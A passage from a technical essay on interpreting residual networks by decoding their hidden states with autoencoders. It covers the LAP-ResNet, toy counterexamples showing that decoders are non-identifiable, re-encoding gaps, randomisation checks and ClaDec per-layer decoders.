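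The LAP-ResNet's training objective, which penalises movement, is therefore largely why its decoded images change less from block to block. This makes the images weaker evidence that the network preserves information. Even a network whose blocks do nothing would pass the test perfectly. Its transport cost would be zero, all its decodings would be identical, and the two-layer head of the MNIST network could still classify most digits.

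Short displacements can also destroy information. Suppose the encoder places two different digits 0.1 apart, and a block moves each of them 0.05 to the midpoint. No later layer can then distinguish them, but the move adds only 0.0025 to each digit's transport cost and changes neither picture by more than $0.05L$. By contrast, a block that adds the same long displacement to every state loses no information, because the next layer can subtract it, but it may change the pictures completely.

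The experiment still adds something to the calculation, because the bound is only an upper limit on how much the pictures can change. The ordinary network could have moved its states a long way in directions that barely affect the decoder's output, and the two strips would then have looked alike. They look different, so at least some of the ordinary network's extra movement shows up in the pictures. Since the LAP-ResNet is almost as accurate without it, that movement was not necessary for classifying the digits. Dividing the change in each picture by the length of the movement that caused it would show whether the LAP-ResNet moves its states in directions that affect the decoder's output less, or just moves them less far. The lengths are easy to compute from the trained networks.

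Karkar and colleagues give a theoretical argument for preservation. They prove that, under certain conditions, a solution that moves the data least exists and is an optimal transport map. Known results about the regularity of such maps then show that, if the encoded images and the final states both have smooth densities, the map is smooth and has a smooth inverse everywhere except on a negligible set. A map with an inverse loses no information, because one can compute the original state from the final one.

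This probably does not apply to the decoded network. A density requires the encoded images to fill some volume of the latent space. If the autoencoder expands its input, as the encoder in the main MNIST network does, the encoded images fill no volume and the condition fails. Training also finds only an approximate solution. For a network close to an optimal map, the paper guarantees only that inputs starting close together end up fairly close together, up to an error, so two different digits could still end up in the same place.

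### Karkar's thesis and later uses of a decoder

Karkar later wrote a doctoral thesis at Sorbonne Université, *Unveiling the Transport Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2023). His laboratory's page, ISIR's *Skander Karkar*, lists it with two other papers from that year. The abstract published by EDITE, his doctoral school in Paris, describes the thesis as three papers. One is the 2020 paper on least action. Another applies the transport penalty to networks trained in separate modules, without passing gradients back between them, which saves a lot of memory. The third treats a network as a dynamical system to detect adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The abstract doesn't mention decoded images.

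No one appears to have published a repetition of the MNIST experiment. The closest recent work is in *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025), a paper on learning to classify unfamiliar kinds of images from a few examples. Its method reconstructs an image's features, which are grids of numbers. To display them, the paper trains a decoder, roughly a mirror image of its ten-layer residual network, to recover original images from the encoder's features, and then applies it to the reconstructed features. As in the MNIST experiment, the decoder receives inputs that did not come straight from the encoder. But the pictures show reconstructed features rather than the successive blocks of a classifier, so they don't test whether the MNIST result holds elsewhere.

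## What a decoded image establishes about a block

If the picture after block $k$ looks like a 4, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents a 4 at that point, meaning that the later layers will treat the state as they would treat the state of a real 4. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The state $x_k$ lies in or near the encoded set, where training shaped the decoder.
2. The decoder responds to the directions in which the blocks have moved the state.
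3. The later layers use the features that the picture displays.

A low reconstruction loss guarantees none of them, because it concerns only the encoder's own outputs.

### One network, two strips

Let an "image" be a single number $x$, and let the encoder map it to $\varphi(x) = (x, 0)$. Two blocks follow. The first adds $(0, 2)$ to every state and the second adds $(-1, 1)$. Now take two decoders, $D(z) = z_1$ and $D'(z) = z_1 + 5z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two numbers in the state. For the input 3 they give:

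| | State | Picture from $D$ | Picture from $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | $(3, 0)$ | 3 | 3 |
| After the first block | $(3, 2)$ | 3 | 13 |
| After the second block | $(2, 3)$ | 2 | 17 |

Both decoders reconstruct every input perfectly, because the encoder always sets $z_2$ to 0. But the first block seems to do nothing when its output is decoded with $D$, and to transform the image when it is decoded with $D'$. The network and its encoder give no reason to prefer one strip over the other.

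Any decoder of the form $z_1 + cz_2$ would reconstruct just as well, and its picture after the first block would be $3 + 2c$, which can be any number depending on $c$. Training doesn't determine $c$ either. If the decoder is $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$ and gradient descent adjusts both weights, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w_2$ is $2 \cdot \text{error} \cdot z_2$, which is always 0 because $z_2$ is 0 throughout training. So $w_2$ keeps its random starting value, and the picture after the first block depends on that value.

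Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would eventually bring $w_2$ to 0, but it can take a long time. Karkar and colleagues trained their networks with a learning rate of 0.01, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001. At those settings, a weight that receives no other gradient loses only about 13% of its value in 30 passes through MNIST, so a weight that starts at 5 would end at about 4.3. They don't give separate settings for the autoencoder.

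The same thing happens in higher dimensions. If $D(\varphi(x)) = x$ for every image, differentiating both sides gives

$$J_D(\varphi(x))\, J_\varphi(x) = I$$

where $J_\varphi$ and $J_D$ are the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and the decoder, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This equation fixes how the decoder responds to movement along the encoded set. With 784 pixels there are at most 784 such directions, out of 6,272 in the latent space of the main MNIST network. The equation places no condition on the response in the remaining directions.

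Real encoders are usually nonlinear, so the set of encoded images is curved. A direction that leads away from the set near one seven may run along it near another digit, in which case training affects the decoder's response in that direction. This constrains the decoder more than in the toy example, but a flexible decoder can still respond differently to the same direction near each digit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well and better estimates of uncertainty don't remove the ambiguity. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one. For decoded images, that means showing strips from more than one decoder.

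It takes little compute to check which details come from the decoder, by training several decoders from different random seeds on the same frozen encoder and giving them all the same states. Their images should be nearly the same for $x_0$, and the difference there is the baseline. If the images differ much more for $x_5$, the details that differ come from the decoders, not the blocks. In the example, $D$ and $D'$ give the same result for the encoder's output and then differ by 10 and by 15.

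Agreement between decoders is weaker evidence than disagreement, because decoders with the same architecture and training settings can share a bias that leads them all to the same mistake. With strong weight decay, every decoder in the example would end up close to $D$, and all of them would show an unchanged 3 after a block that has moved the state by 2. So it is worth varying the architecture and the weight decay as well as the seed. The check follows from the definitions, but Karkar and colleagues published only one strip of decodings for each network and no comparison between decoders, so it isn't known how much their pictures depend on the particular decoder they trained.

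### States outside the encoded set

The premise that $x_k$ lies where the decoder was trained is doubtful for most blocks in a network like the MNIST one. The decoder was trained on a set with at most 784 dimensions, within a space of 6,272. On average, at most an eighth of a random displacement's squared length lies along that set, and the rest leads away from it. Trained displacements are not random, but training on labels does nothing to keep them along the set.

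A decoder's output for codes outside the encoded set depends on its training. *LDC-VAE* (2021) describes the simplest outcome, in variational autoencoders. The encoder in these models outputs a probability distribution over codes, and new images are generated by decoding randomly drawn codes. Some of these codes come from regions that the encoder never reaches, and they may decode to poor images because the decoder was not trained on codes from those regions.

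Other autoencoders give good-looking images in such regions. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, analysed autoencoders whose training discourages plain copying. A denoising autoencoder, for example, receives an image with random noise added and has to return the clean original. They prove that with noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible reconstruction $r(x)$ is

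$$r(x) \approx x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the data. The reconstruction is the input plus a small step towards more probable images. If an image lies slightly off the data, the autoencoder therefore moves it back, and the result looks more like real data than the input did.

Alain and Bengio illustrated this with 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. Near the spiral, the trained autoencoder moved points towards it. Halfway between two arms of the spiral, it barely moved them, although there were no data there, because the pulls towards the two arms cancelled out. Far from the spiral, its behaviour varied from run to run, and they showed two of the most visually appealing runs. In another example, an autoencoder that had failed to train properly moved points in the wrong direction in regions far from the data.

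The theorem concerns noise added to images, whereas a residual block moves the code. Adding noise to the codes during decoder training would be closer to what happens in a strip. In the toy example, noise of variance $s^2$ in $z_2$ adds $w_2^2s^2$ to the expected loss, so training would drive $w_2$ to 0 and yield $D$. The decoded images then stay sensible for states off the encoded set, but only because the decoder's output no longer changes as a state moves away from that set. A decoder that gives sensible images for such states may therefore be poor at showing how far they are from the encoded set.

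Memorisation can also produce a good picture of an unfamiliar state. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained very large autoencoders on small datasets until the reconstruction error was almost zero. When they gave a network a corrupted image and repeatedly fed its output back in as input, the outputs usually converged on a training image. One network stored 2,000 MNIST digits this way, and another stored 500 photographs. Some badly corrupted photographs led to a different training photograph that resembled the original.

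With a decoder like that, a crisp 4 in a strip could be a memorised training image. This is less of a worry because the strip uses the decoder only once per state, and because the effect depends on the conditions of training. A single pass through the memorising MNIST network could look much like plain copying on test digits, and the stored images appeared only after many passes. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) found that, in a theoretical limit of very wide networks, whether several training examples become end points of repeated passes depends on how large the input vectors are. Comparing each decoded picture with its nearest training image would be a simple precaution.

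### The re-encoding gap

To find out whether a state is one the decoder can handle, one can encode its picture again and measure how far the result is from the state:

$$g_k = \lVert \varphi(D(x_k)) - x_k \rVert$$

If this re-encoding gap is small, the state is close to the code of the very picture on display. If it is large, the picture is a poor substitute for the state, whatever it looks like. For the toy network the gaps are:

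| | State | Gap with $D$ | Gap with $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | $(3, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| After the first block | $(3, 2)$ | 2 | 10.2 |
| After the second block | $(2, 3)$ | 3 | 15.3 |

Both decoders fail the check after the first block. The gap with $D$ equals the distance from the state to the encoded set, which is the smallest gap any decoder could achieve. $D'$ adds a large error of its own.

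The gap needs a baseline because some gap is normal even for images the model itself generates. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a variational autoencoder does not necessarily encode its own decoder's typical images consistently. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves that the encoder's average output approaches the inverse of the decoder as the model's assumed pixel noise goes to zero. In that limit, the gap would vanish for images from the decoder, but real models only come close to it. The practical baseline is $g_0$, the gap for the encoder's own output, averaged over many test digits. A gap after block 5 that is not much larger than $g_0$ is reassuring.

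Even when a state barely moves after being decoded and encoded again, its picture may not be a real digit. The points halfway between the arms of the spiral also barely move under reconstruction, though there are no data near them. Similarly, a state halfway between the codes of a 4 and a 9 might decode to a half-closed loop and return to almost the same place when encoded again. The small gap shows that the state matches its picture, but a person can judge from the picture whether anyone would write such a digit.

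The closest published use of this check is in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025). They study the vector $\varphi(D(z)) - z$, whose length is the re-encoding gap, as a property of the autoencoder at every point $z$ of its latent space. They prove that under certain conditions this vector points towards codes more common in the data, the latent-space counterpart of Alain and Bengio's result. They also argue that autoencoders with equally low reconstruction loss can behave differently outside the training data, as $D$ and $D'$ do.

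In one experiment, Fumero and colleagues used these vectors to recognise images unlike the training data. They repeatedly decoded and re-encoded each test image's code with a transformer autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet, then measured how far the code stayed, on average, from the end points that training images reach. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted between 26% and 30% of the images from four other datasets. A simpler method based on distances to the training images' codes did worse on all four and accepted every unfamiliar image on two of them.

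These results make it plausible that re-encoding would also detect states outside the encoded set, but they don't test this. Fumero and colleagues started from the codes of real images and used the whole sequence of re-encodings instead of a single gap. A classifier's hidden states can differ from typical codes much more than the code of an unusual photograph does.

### Directions the decoder ignores

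Even when a decoder gives a sensible picture of a state, the picture may not change with the displacement that led there. For a short displacement, the change in the picture is roughly $J_D(x_k)\, v_k(x_k)$. This is exact in the toy example because both decoders are linear. $D$ has the derivatives $(1, 0)$, so the displacements $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$ change its picture by 0 and $-1$. The same displacements change the picture from $D'$, which has the derivatives $(1, 5)$, by 10 and 4.

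A linear decoder from 6,272 numbers to 784 pixels has at least $6{,}272 - 784 = 5{,}488$ independent input directions that don't affect its output. A block can move a state any distance along them without changing the decoded image. With a nonlinear decoder, the same count applies to very short displacements from each state, but the directions can differ between states. The output may also change little or not at all along some of the other 784 directions, because MNIST digits have black borders and training therefore does little to make the border pixels vary.

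Training does not prevent the blocks from moving representations along these ignored directions. If moving sevens along one of these directions makes them easier for the head $F$ to separate from ones, training will produce that movement, and the strip will not show it. Nobody knows how much of the ordinary MNIST network's movement its decoded images show.

One way to estimate it is to compare each trained block with random blocks that move the state equally far:

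1. Run the trained network on an image and record the state $x_k$ and the length of the displacement $v_k(x_k)$.
2. Give a copy of the block new random weights and compute its displacement for the same state.
3. Rescale this random displacement to the recorded length, add it to $x_k$ and decode the result.
4. Repeat this about 20 times and compare the changes in the picture with the change that the trained block produces.

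Without the rescaling, a freshly initialised MNIST block's picture would look better preserved than any trained block's, because the untrained block hardly moves the state. With equal lengths, the blocks differ only in the direction of their movement. If the trained block changes the picture less than nearly all the random ones, its movement lies mostly in directions that barely affect the decoder's output. If it changes the picture more than nearly all of them, training has shifted its movement towards directions that show up in the picture. If the result falls in the middle, the change in the picture reflects little more than the distance moved.

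In the toy example, the first block's displacement has length 2. Under $D$, a random displacement of that length changes the picture by 1.3 on average, while the block doesn't change it at all. Under $D'$, a random displacement changes the picture by 6.5 on average, while the block changes it by 10, which only about one random displacement in eight would match. This check can therefore also give opposite answers for two equally good decoders, so it is worth repeating with several.

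Comparing the LAP-ResNet's displacements with random ones of the same length would show whether its pictures stay steady only because the displacements are short. If the random displacements visibly damaged the digits, training would have produced displacements in directions that leave the digits intact.

Karkar and colleagues don't report such a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reinitialising single blocks as one control for interpretability methods. This is the closest published method to the check, but it doesn't match lengths. The paper also gives a reason for using 20 random draws. The probability that the trained block's result would be more extreme than all 20 by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%.

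### What randomisation tests have found elsewhere

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made randomisation tests well known. A saliency map is an image marking the pixels that mattered most for a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test they replaced its trained weights with random ones, working from the last layer back to the first, and compared the maps before and after. In another they compared the maps of a network trained on images with shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

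Some methods, such as plain gradients, passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

The most relevant results for decoded images come from two methods that multiply the input by the gradient or by an average of gradients. A person could still make out a bird in the map after the weights of several layers had been randomized, but the signs of the map's values lost nearly all relation to the original as soon as the top layers were randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the digit 0 from MNIST remained clearly visible in the maps because the methods multiply by the input. This effect was especially strong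 for MNIST, where most pixels have a value of zero.

A decoded state similarly includes information from the input, because $x_k$ is the encoder's output plus the displacements. If the displacements are short, a decoded seven will look like a seven whether or not the blocks have learned anything about sevens. Seeing that the digit is still recognizable is therefore no better a test here than visual inspection was for saliency maps.

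Later papers extended these tests to other models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a transformer classifier and finds little similarity between the maps before and after. The test can show that a map depends on the weights, but such a map can still be wrong. The paper therefore goes too far in taking the result as a sign that the maps mark what the model really uses.

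The outcome of a test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test on images with more than one object, where the task determines which object matters. For example, one network learns to name the digit in an image, and another learns to name a shape next to it. Guided backpropagation failed the original test but passes on these images because its maps highlight the relevant object.

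This design would suit decoded images. One autoencoder could serve both tasks, with one set of blocks trained to classify digits and another to classify shapes. We would learn nothing about the task from the images if the two sets produced similar strips. If the shape faded from one strip and the digit from the other, the architecture or the autoencoder could hardly explain the difference. Shuffled labels could provide a further control, but a network that memorises random labels may move its states much further, so we would also need to compare displacement lengths.

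### Whether later layers use what the picture shows

If the state lies near the encoded set and the decoder responds to the displacements, the decoded image shows something that is in the state, but the classifier may not use it. For example, the slant of a seven can remain visible through all nine blocks even if the head gives it no weight.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's internal states, have the same problem. According to earlier work summarised in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes detect what the states encode, which can differ from what the network uses. The paper demonstrates this with a language model whose weights are random. A probe trained on the model's states for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. The model had learned nothing about sentiment,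 but its states still carried some information about the words.

Testing whether the network uses what the decoded image shows requires changing the state and observing the effect on the output. A natural test is to replace $x_k$ with $\varphi(D(x_k))$, the code of its decoded image, and run the remaining blocks. If the image contains everything the later layers use to determine the class, the predicted class should stay the same.

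The toy network needs a head for this. One possible head answers yes if the first number in the final state is below 5. Another answers yes if the second number is larger than the first. With the input 3, replacing the state after the first block gives:

| State given to the second block | Final state | First number below 5? | Second number larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $(3, 2)$ | $(2, 3)$ | Yes | Yes |
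| From $D$'s picture, $(3, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ | Yes | No |
| From $D'$'s picture, $(13, 0)$ | $(12, 1)$ | No | No |

With the first head, the picture from $D$ preserves the answer, but the picture from $D'$ changes it. With the second head, both pictures change it. Whether a decoder shows "what the network uses" therefore depends on the head and can't be determined by inspecting the pictures alone.

Even if the answer changes, the picture may not have lost any information about the input. The picture from $D$ after the first block is 3, the original input, so it can't have lost any. The answer changes because the second head relies on the 2 that the first block adds to every state, and re-encoding removes that 2. In a real network, too, the code of a picture resembles an output of the encoder. The sixth block has never received anything like that during training and may fail on it for that reason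 alone.

Adding the average difference $x_k - \varphi(D(x_k))$ over many images to every replacement can correct this, at least partly. In the toy example, the difference is $(0, 2)$ for $D$ and $(-10, 2)$ for $D'$, whatever the input. Adding it restores the state $(3, 2)$ exactly, so both heads produce their original outputs. In a real network, the difference would vary between images, and the correction would remove only its constant part. The average should be computed over all classes together, since a separate average for each class would add information about the correct class to the replacement.

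An unchanged predicted class is also ambiguous. In the network of constant state size that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested, removing most of the later blocks hardly affected accuracy. If the MNIST network behaves similarly, almost any reasonable replacement for $x_6$ will leave the class unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related problem: disabling part of a network may not change the output because another part compensates. The replacement therefore needs a control, such as substituting $x_0$ for $x_k$, which amounts to skipping the first $k$ blocks. If the picture's code leaves the class unchanged, that result means little unless the control changes the class.

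The most informative cases are those in which the decoded picture looks like a different digit from the input. Suppose a nine decodes to something like a 4 after the fifth block, but the network still classifies it as a nine. We can test this by replacing the state with the code of the picture. If the network now outputs "four", the later layers had been using information that the picture omits. If it still outputs "nine", the later layers process this code as a nine even though the picture looks like a 4 to us. In either case, it would be wrong to conclude from the picture that the network had classified the digit as a 4.

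Finally, a picture that passes the replacement check is an adequate summary for the later layers, but not necessarily the only one, because two different decoders can both pass. With the correction, $D$ and $D'$ pass for every input and both heads, though one picture is 3 and the other is 13. Interchange interventions, a more general kind of experiment that replaces an internal state with one from another input, have the same problem. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a high score for one explanation in such experiments does not rule out a high score for an incompatible one.

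### Which readings survive

An unchanged picture does not prove that a block is idle. The first toy block moves the state by 2, but under $D$ the picture stays at 3. That move may even determine the output, as it does for the head that compares the two numbers. Measuring a block's displacement shows whether it is idle and requires no decoder.

A garbled picture does not prove that a block has destroyed information. Under $D'$ the 3 becomes 17, but the final state is $(2, 3)$, and adding 1 to its first number recovers the input. The blocks have moved the state to a place where $D'$ gives a misleading picture. A decoder trained on states from that place would return 3. Training such a decoder is the standard way to find out what a layer retains.

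Two conclusions hold without any of the three premises. If the picture changes from one block to the next, the state must have changed, because a fixed decoder always gives the same picture for the same state. And if a person can tell from the decoded pictures of many sevens how each original was slanted, the states must still contain the slant, because a decoder can't supply information about a particular image that is missing from the state. This second conclusion holds whether or not the states lie in the encoded set, and whether or not the classifier uses the slant. It requires many images because a decoder that returned the same neat seven for every state would still produce a legible strip, but one with no information about how any of the originals were slanted.

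Karkar and colleagues claim only that the LAP-ResNet's pictures let one visualise the preservation of information "from the point of view of a pretrained autoencoder". If the decoded digits remain recognisable and individual throughout, this description is fair, and the pictures set a lower limit on what the states retain. The comparison with the ordinary network is weaker, because that network's states could contain just as much information about the original digit even though their pictures change more.

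## Training a separate decoder for each layer

When the picture from a fixed decoder changes, the state has changed, but it may still contain all the information it did before. To find out how much it contains, one can train a new decoder to reconstruct many images from that layer's outputs. The classifier stays unchanged, so the method works on networks that are already trained, including those whose blocks change the shape of the data. It requires a separate round of training for each layer.

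### From feature inversion to layer-by-layer measurement

The method grew out of feature inversion, the search for an image that produces a given activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this without a decoder. They started from random noise and adjusted the image $x$ by gradient descent to reduce

$$\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

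where $\Phi$ is the network up to the chosen layer, $x_0$ is here the original image, and $R$ penalises pixel patterns that are rare in photographs. The first few layers of an ImageNet classifier gave back nearly the original photograph. From the last layers, a flamingo came back as several flamingos or parts of them, at different positions and scales. The network barely distinguishes such images from the original, so the search can end at any of them. With a much weaker penalty, the images still matched the activation closely but hardly looked like photographs at all.

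Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a trained decoder for each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. This changed what the pictures mean. A decoder trained on squared error approximates

$$f(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = z\,]$$

which is the average of all natural images that produce the activation $z$. If a layer has discarded the exact position of an edge, the average contains the edge at every possible position, and the result is a blur. Blur therefore marks what the layer leaves open. Reconstructions from AlexNet's top layers were blurry but kept the colours and rough positions of objects, which the sharper images from Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had lost.

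The average also includes details inferred from what is typical of photographs. In another experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed hand-designed features from greyscale versions of photographs and trained a decoder to output colour. The decoder often made grass green and sky blue, as they are in most photographs, and occasionally produced the wrong colour. A detail in a reconstruction may therefore be absent from the layer and only correlate with something that is present.

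Researchers still train decoders on frozen layers, now often to measure reconstruction accuracy rather than to produce images. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) does this for each of the 24 layers of DINOv3-L, a large pretrained vision transformer. Accuracy falls from 40.95 decibels at the first layer to 28.09 at the last, a roughly 19-fold increase in squared error. Each decoder was deliberately overfitted to a few images, so these figures provide little evidence of how well it would reconstruct others.

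Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of how much of its own input each convolutional layer preserves. For nine ImageNet classifiers, they fitted a linear decoder to 40,000 small patches of each layer's input and measured how much of the variance it recovered on 8,000 others. In seven of the nine networks, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer with filters larger than 1 by 1, but only 10% to 40% at the last. Larger decoders recovered more wherever a layer really compressed its input, so the authors treat the figures as lower limits.

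For residual networks, these figures don't measure how much information remains after a block. Spiridonov and colleagues examine single convolutional layers, which lie inside $v_k$. The block then adds the output of $v_k$ to $x_k$, so a detail lost inside $v_k$ may well survive in the sum.

### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

The fullest treatment of per-layer decoders as a way to explain classifiers is ClaDec, short for "classifier-decoder". Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, take a trained classifier $C$, cut it off after a layer $L$ and use the first part as an encoder. They keep its weights fixed and train a decoder $D_L$ with the loss

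$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Loss}(C(\hat{x}), y), \qquad \hat{x} = D_L(L(x))$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels and $y$ is the true class. With $\alpha = 0$, the decoder learns only to reconstruct. A larger $\alpha$ also rewards pictures that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

A reconstruction may be blurry because the layer lost the details or because the decoder can't reproduce them. To separate these causes, Schneider and Vlachos train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder and decoder learn together solely to reconstruct the image. It has to pass the image through a layer of the same size, so its errors show roughly what that architecture can't avoid. The explanation consists of the original image, the reference's reconstruction and the classifier's reconstruction. Only flaws that are missing from the reference's reconstruction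 count as losses caused by the classifier.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had already made this comparison for AlexNet. Autoencoders with the same architecture reconstructed the image almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. From the layers above it, their reconstructions were much better than those from the frozen network. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this gap to estimate how much information AlexNet lost because it was trained on labels.

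A classifier's layer might reconstruct its input badly overall and still preserve the information that determines the class. Suppose an input consists of two independent numbers with mean zero, $x_1$ with variance 4 and $x_2$ with variance 1, and the layer has room for only one number. An autoencoder keeps $x_1$, because losing $x_2$ gives an average squared error of only 1. If the class depends only on $x_2$, a classifier keeps $x_2$ instead. The best decoder for the classifier's layer then returns $x_2$ exactly and 0, the mean, for $x_1$, so its average squared error is 4, four times the autoencoder's.

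Schneider and Vlachos test whether ClaDec's reconstructions preserve what the original classifier relies on. They train one new classifier from scratch on these reconstructions and another on those from the reference. If ClaDec does preserve that information, the first classifier should do better, even though ClaDec's reconstructions are less accurate copies.

### Results on clothing and digits

The main results come from VGG-5, a small convolutional network without residual connections, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Layers are numbered backwards from the output, so layer −1 is the last.

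| Layer | Reconstruction loss, ClaDec | Reconstruction loss, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| −3 | 4.56 | 3.63 | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| −1 | 28.6 | 8.48 | 89.0% | 83.0% |

At layer −5, the classifier has discarded almost no information. At layer −3, its loss is 4.56, but a reference autoencoder of the same shape already has a loss of 3.63, so the classifier accounts for only part of the loss. At the last layer, which has only ten numbers, one per class, the classifier's loss is more than three times the reference's.

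The accuracy gain is large only at the last layer. At layer −5 it is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain at the last layer is not very surprising, because the ten class scores mostly indicate the kind of garment. The decoder therefore draws a typical one, which a new classifier can easily recognize. The original classifier's accuracy already showed that this layer separates the classes well.

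In the decoded pictures, one sandal that the network misclassifies looks like a sneaker by layer −3. The dark gaps between its straps have closed, while the reference still shows a sandal. A correctly classified sandal still has these gaps at the same layer.

The sneaker-like picture decoded from layer −3 shows only that the layer no longer clearly separates this sandal from sneakers. The decoder outputs an average over training images with similar states. Suppose four out of five of these are sneakers with a brightness of 0.5 at a certain pixel, and one is a sandal with a black gap there. The decoder outputs 0.4 at that pixel, so the gap nearly disappears, even though the state may still slightly favour a sandal.

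The 2020 paper also applies ClaDec after each block of a residual network, ResNet-10, but omits the results because the two architectures reportedly behaved similarly. The extended version, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), includes them, along with results for a larger network, VGG-11. In these experiments, the accuracy gain at the last layer mostly disappears or reverses, so the 6-point gain in the 2020 paper was not typical. On Fashion-MNIST with VGG-11, the new classifier reaches 90.5% on ClaDec's pictures and 91.7% on the reference's. With ResNet-10, it reaches 91.6% and 92.2%. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-10, ClaDec is 12 points behind. Small gains remain at many earlier layers, and at the last layer on MNIST.

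For the question of what residual blocks do to digits, the ResNet-10 results on MNIST are the most useful.

| Layer of ResNet-10 | Reconstruction loss, ClaDec | Reconstruction loss, reference |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| −4 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |
| −3 | 0.0045 | 0.0002 |
| −2 | 0.0148 | 0.0004 |
| −1 | 0.1722 | 0.0194 |

The loss rises at every step but stays below a tenth of its final value until the final linear layer. In the published examples, the decoders reconstruct the digits 5 and 6 accurately from every layer except the last. The reconstruction of a 9 that the network misclassifies as a 7 changes earlier. At layer −3 it still looks like a 9 whose loop has not quite closed, at layer −2 the opening is wider, and at the last layer it is a 7. These reconstructions are the closest published counterpart to the strips of Karkar and colleagues. But ResNet-10's grids shrink with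 depth and it has no pretrained encoder, so its losses don't apply to their nine-block networks.

The reference is also an imperfect baseline. At layer −5 of ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100, its loss is 0.005 and ClaDec's is 0.003, even though the reference's encoder could be adjusted during training and its loss should have been at least as low. Small gaps between the two may only reflect how well each training run went.

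Schneider and Vlachos also trained decoders on a classifier with random weights. The reconstruction loss was 5.4, compared with 6.1 for the fully trained classifier and 3.3 for the reference. An untrained layer can therefore retain a lot of information about its input, and training on labels removed some of it. But a new classifier learned more from the trained network's pictures, reaching 89.5% accuracy with them and 85.0% with the random network's.

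Schneider and Vlachos also tested whether the reconstructions reflect what the classifier uses. They covered part of each image with a grey square, tried 16 positions, and ranked the positions by how much the reconstruction changed under the square. With reconstructions from the last layer of ResNet-10 on Fashion-MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was 81.4% when the highest-ranked part was covered and 91.4% when the lowest-ranked part was covered. With reconstructions from layer −5, the figures were 87.8% and 88.5%, so the ranking was nearly useless. An early layer preserves almost everything, including the grey square, so its reconstruction can't show which parts will matter later.

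### Adding the classifier's loss

The parameter $\alpha$ is meant to bring the pictures closer to the classifier. For the last convolutional layer of the VGG network, a new classifier reaches 88.2% accuracy on pictures from a decoder trained only on the reconstruction loss, and about 90% when the classification loss also has some weight. When the decoder is trained only on the classification loss, the original classifier labels all the pictures correctly with almost no loss, but a person can't recognize anything in them.

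The 2020 table of these results seems to have its labels the wrong way round. It lists the unrecognisable pictures under $\alpha = 0$, but according to the equation and the text they belong under $\alpha = 1$. The 2022 version prints the same numbers with the labels reversed, but some totals still don't match the equation. For $\alpha = 0.9$, the printed losses of 8.35 and 0.75 should give a total of $0.1 \times 8.35 + 0.9 \times 0.75 \approx 1.51$, but the table gives 0.84. These discrepancies leave the exact weights uncertain, though the direction of the effect is clear.

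The classification term uses the true class, so training pushes the decoder to draw features that make the classifier predict that class, whether or not the layer contained them. The unrecognisable pictures are an extreme case. Higher accuracy on pictures from a decoder trained with this term is therefore weak evidence that they are more faithful to the layer, and $\alpha = 0$ is the safer choice for finding out what a layer retains.

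With $\alpha = 0$, the decoder needs no labels, only images similar to the classifier's training data. Schneider and Vlachos estimate that an explanation takes roughly as much computation as training the model. They also asked 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning, to compare original garments with ClaDec reconstructions, and judged 98% of the 295 answers valid. People could evidently describe how the pictures differed, but they didn't see the reference's reconstruction, so we don't know whether they could have distinguished what the classifier lost from what the decoder lost.

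### Information kept and movement shown

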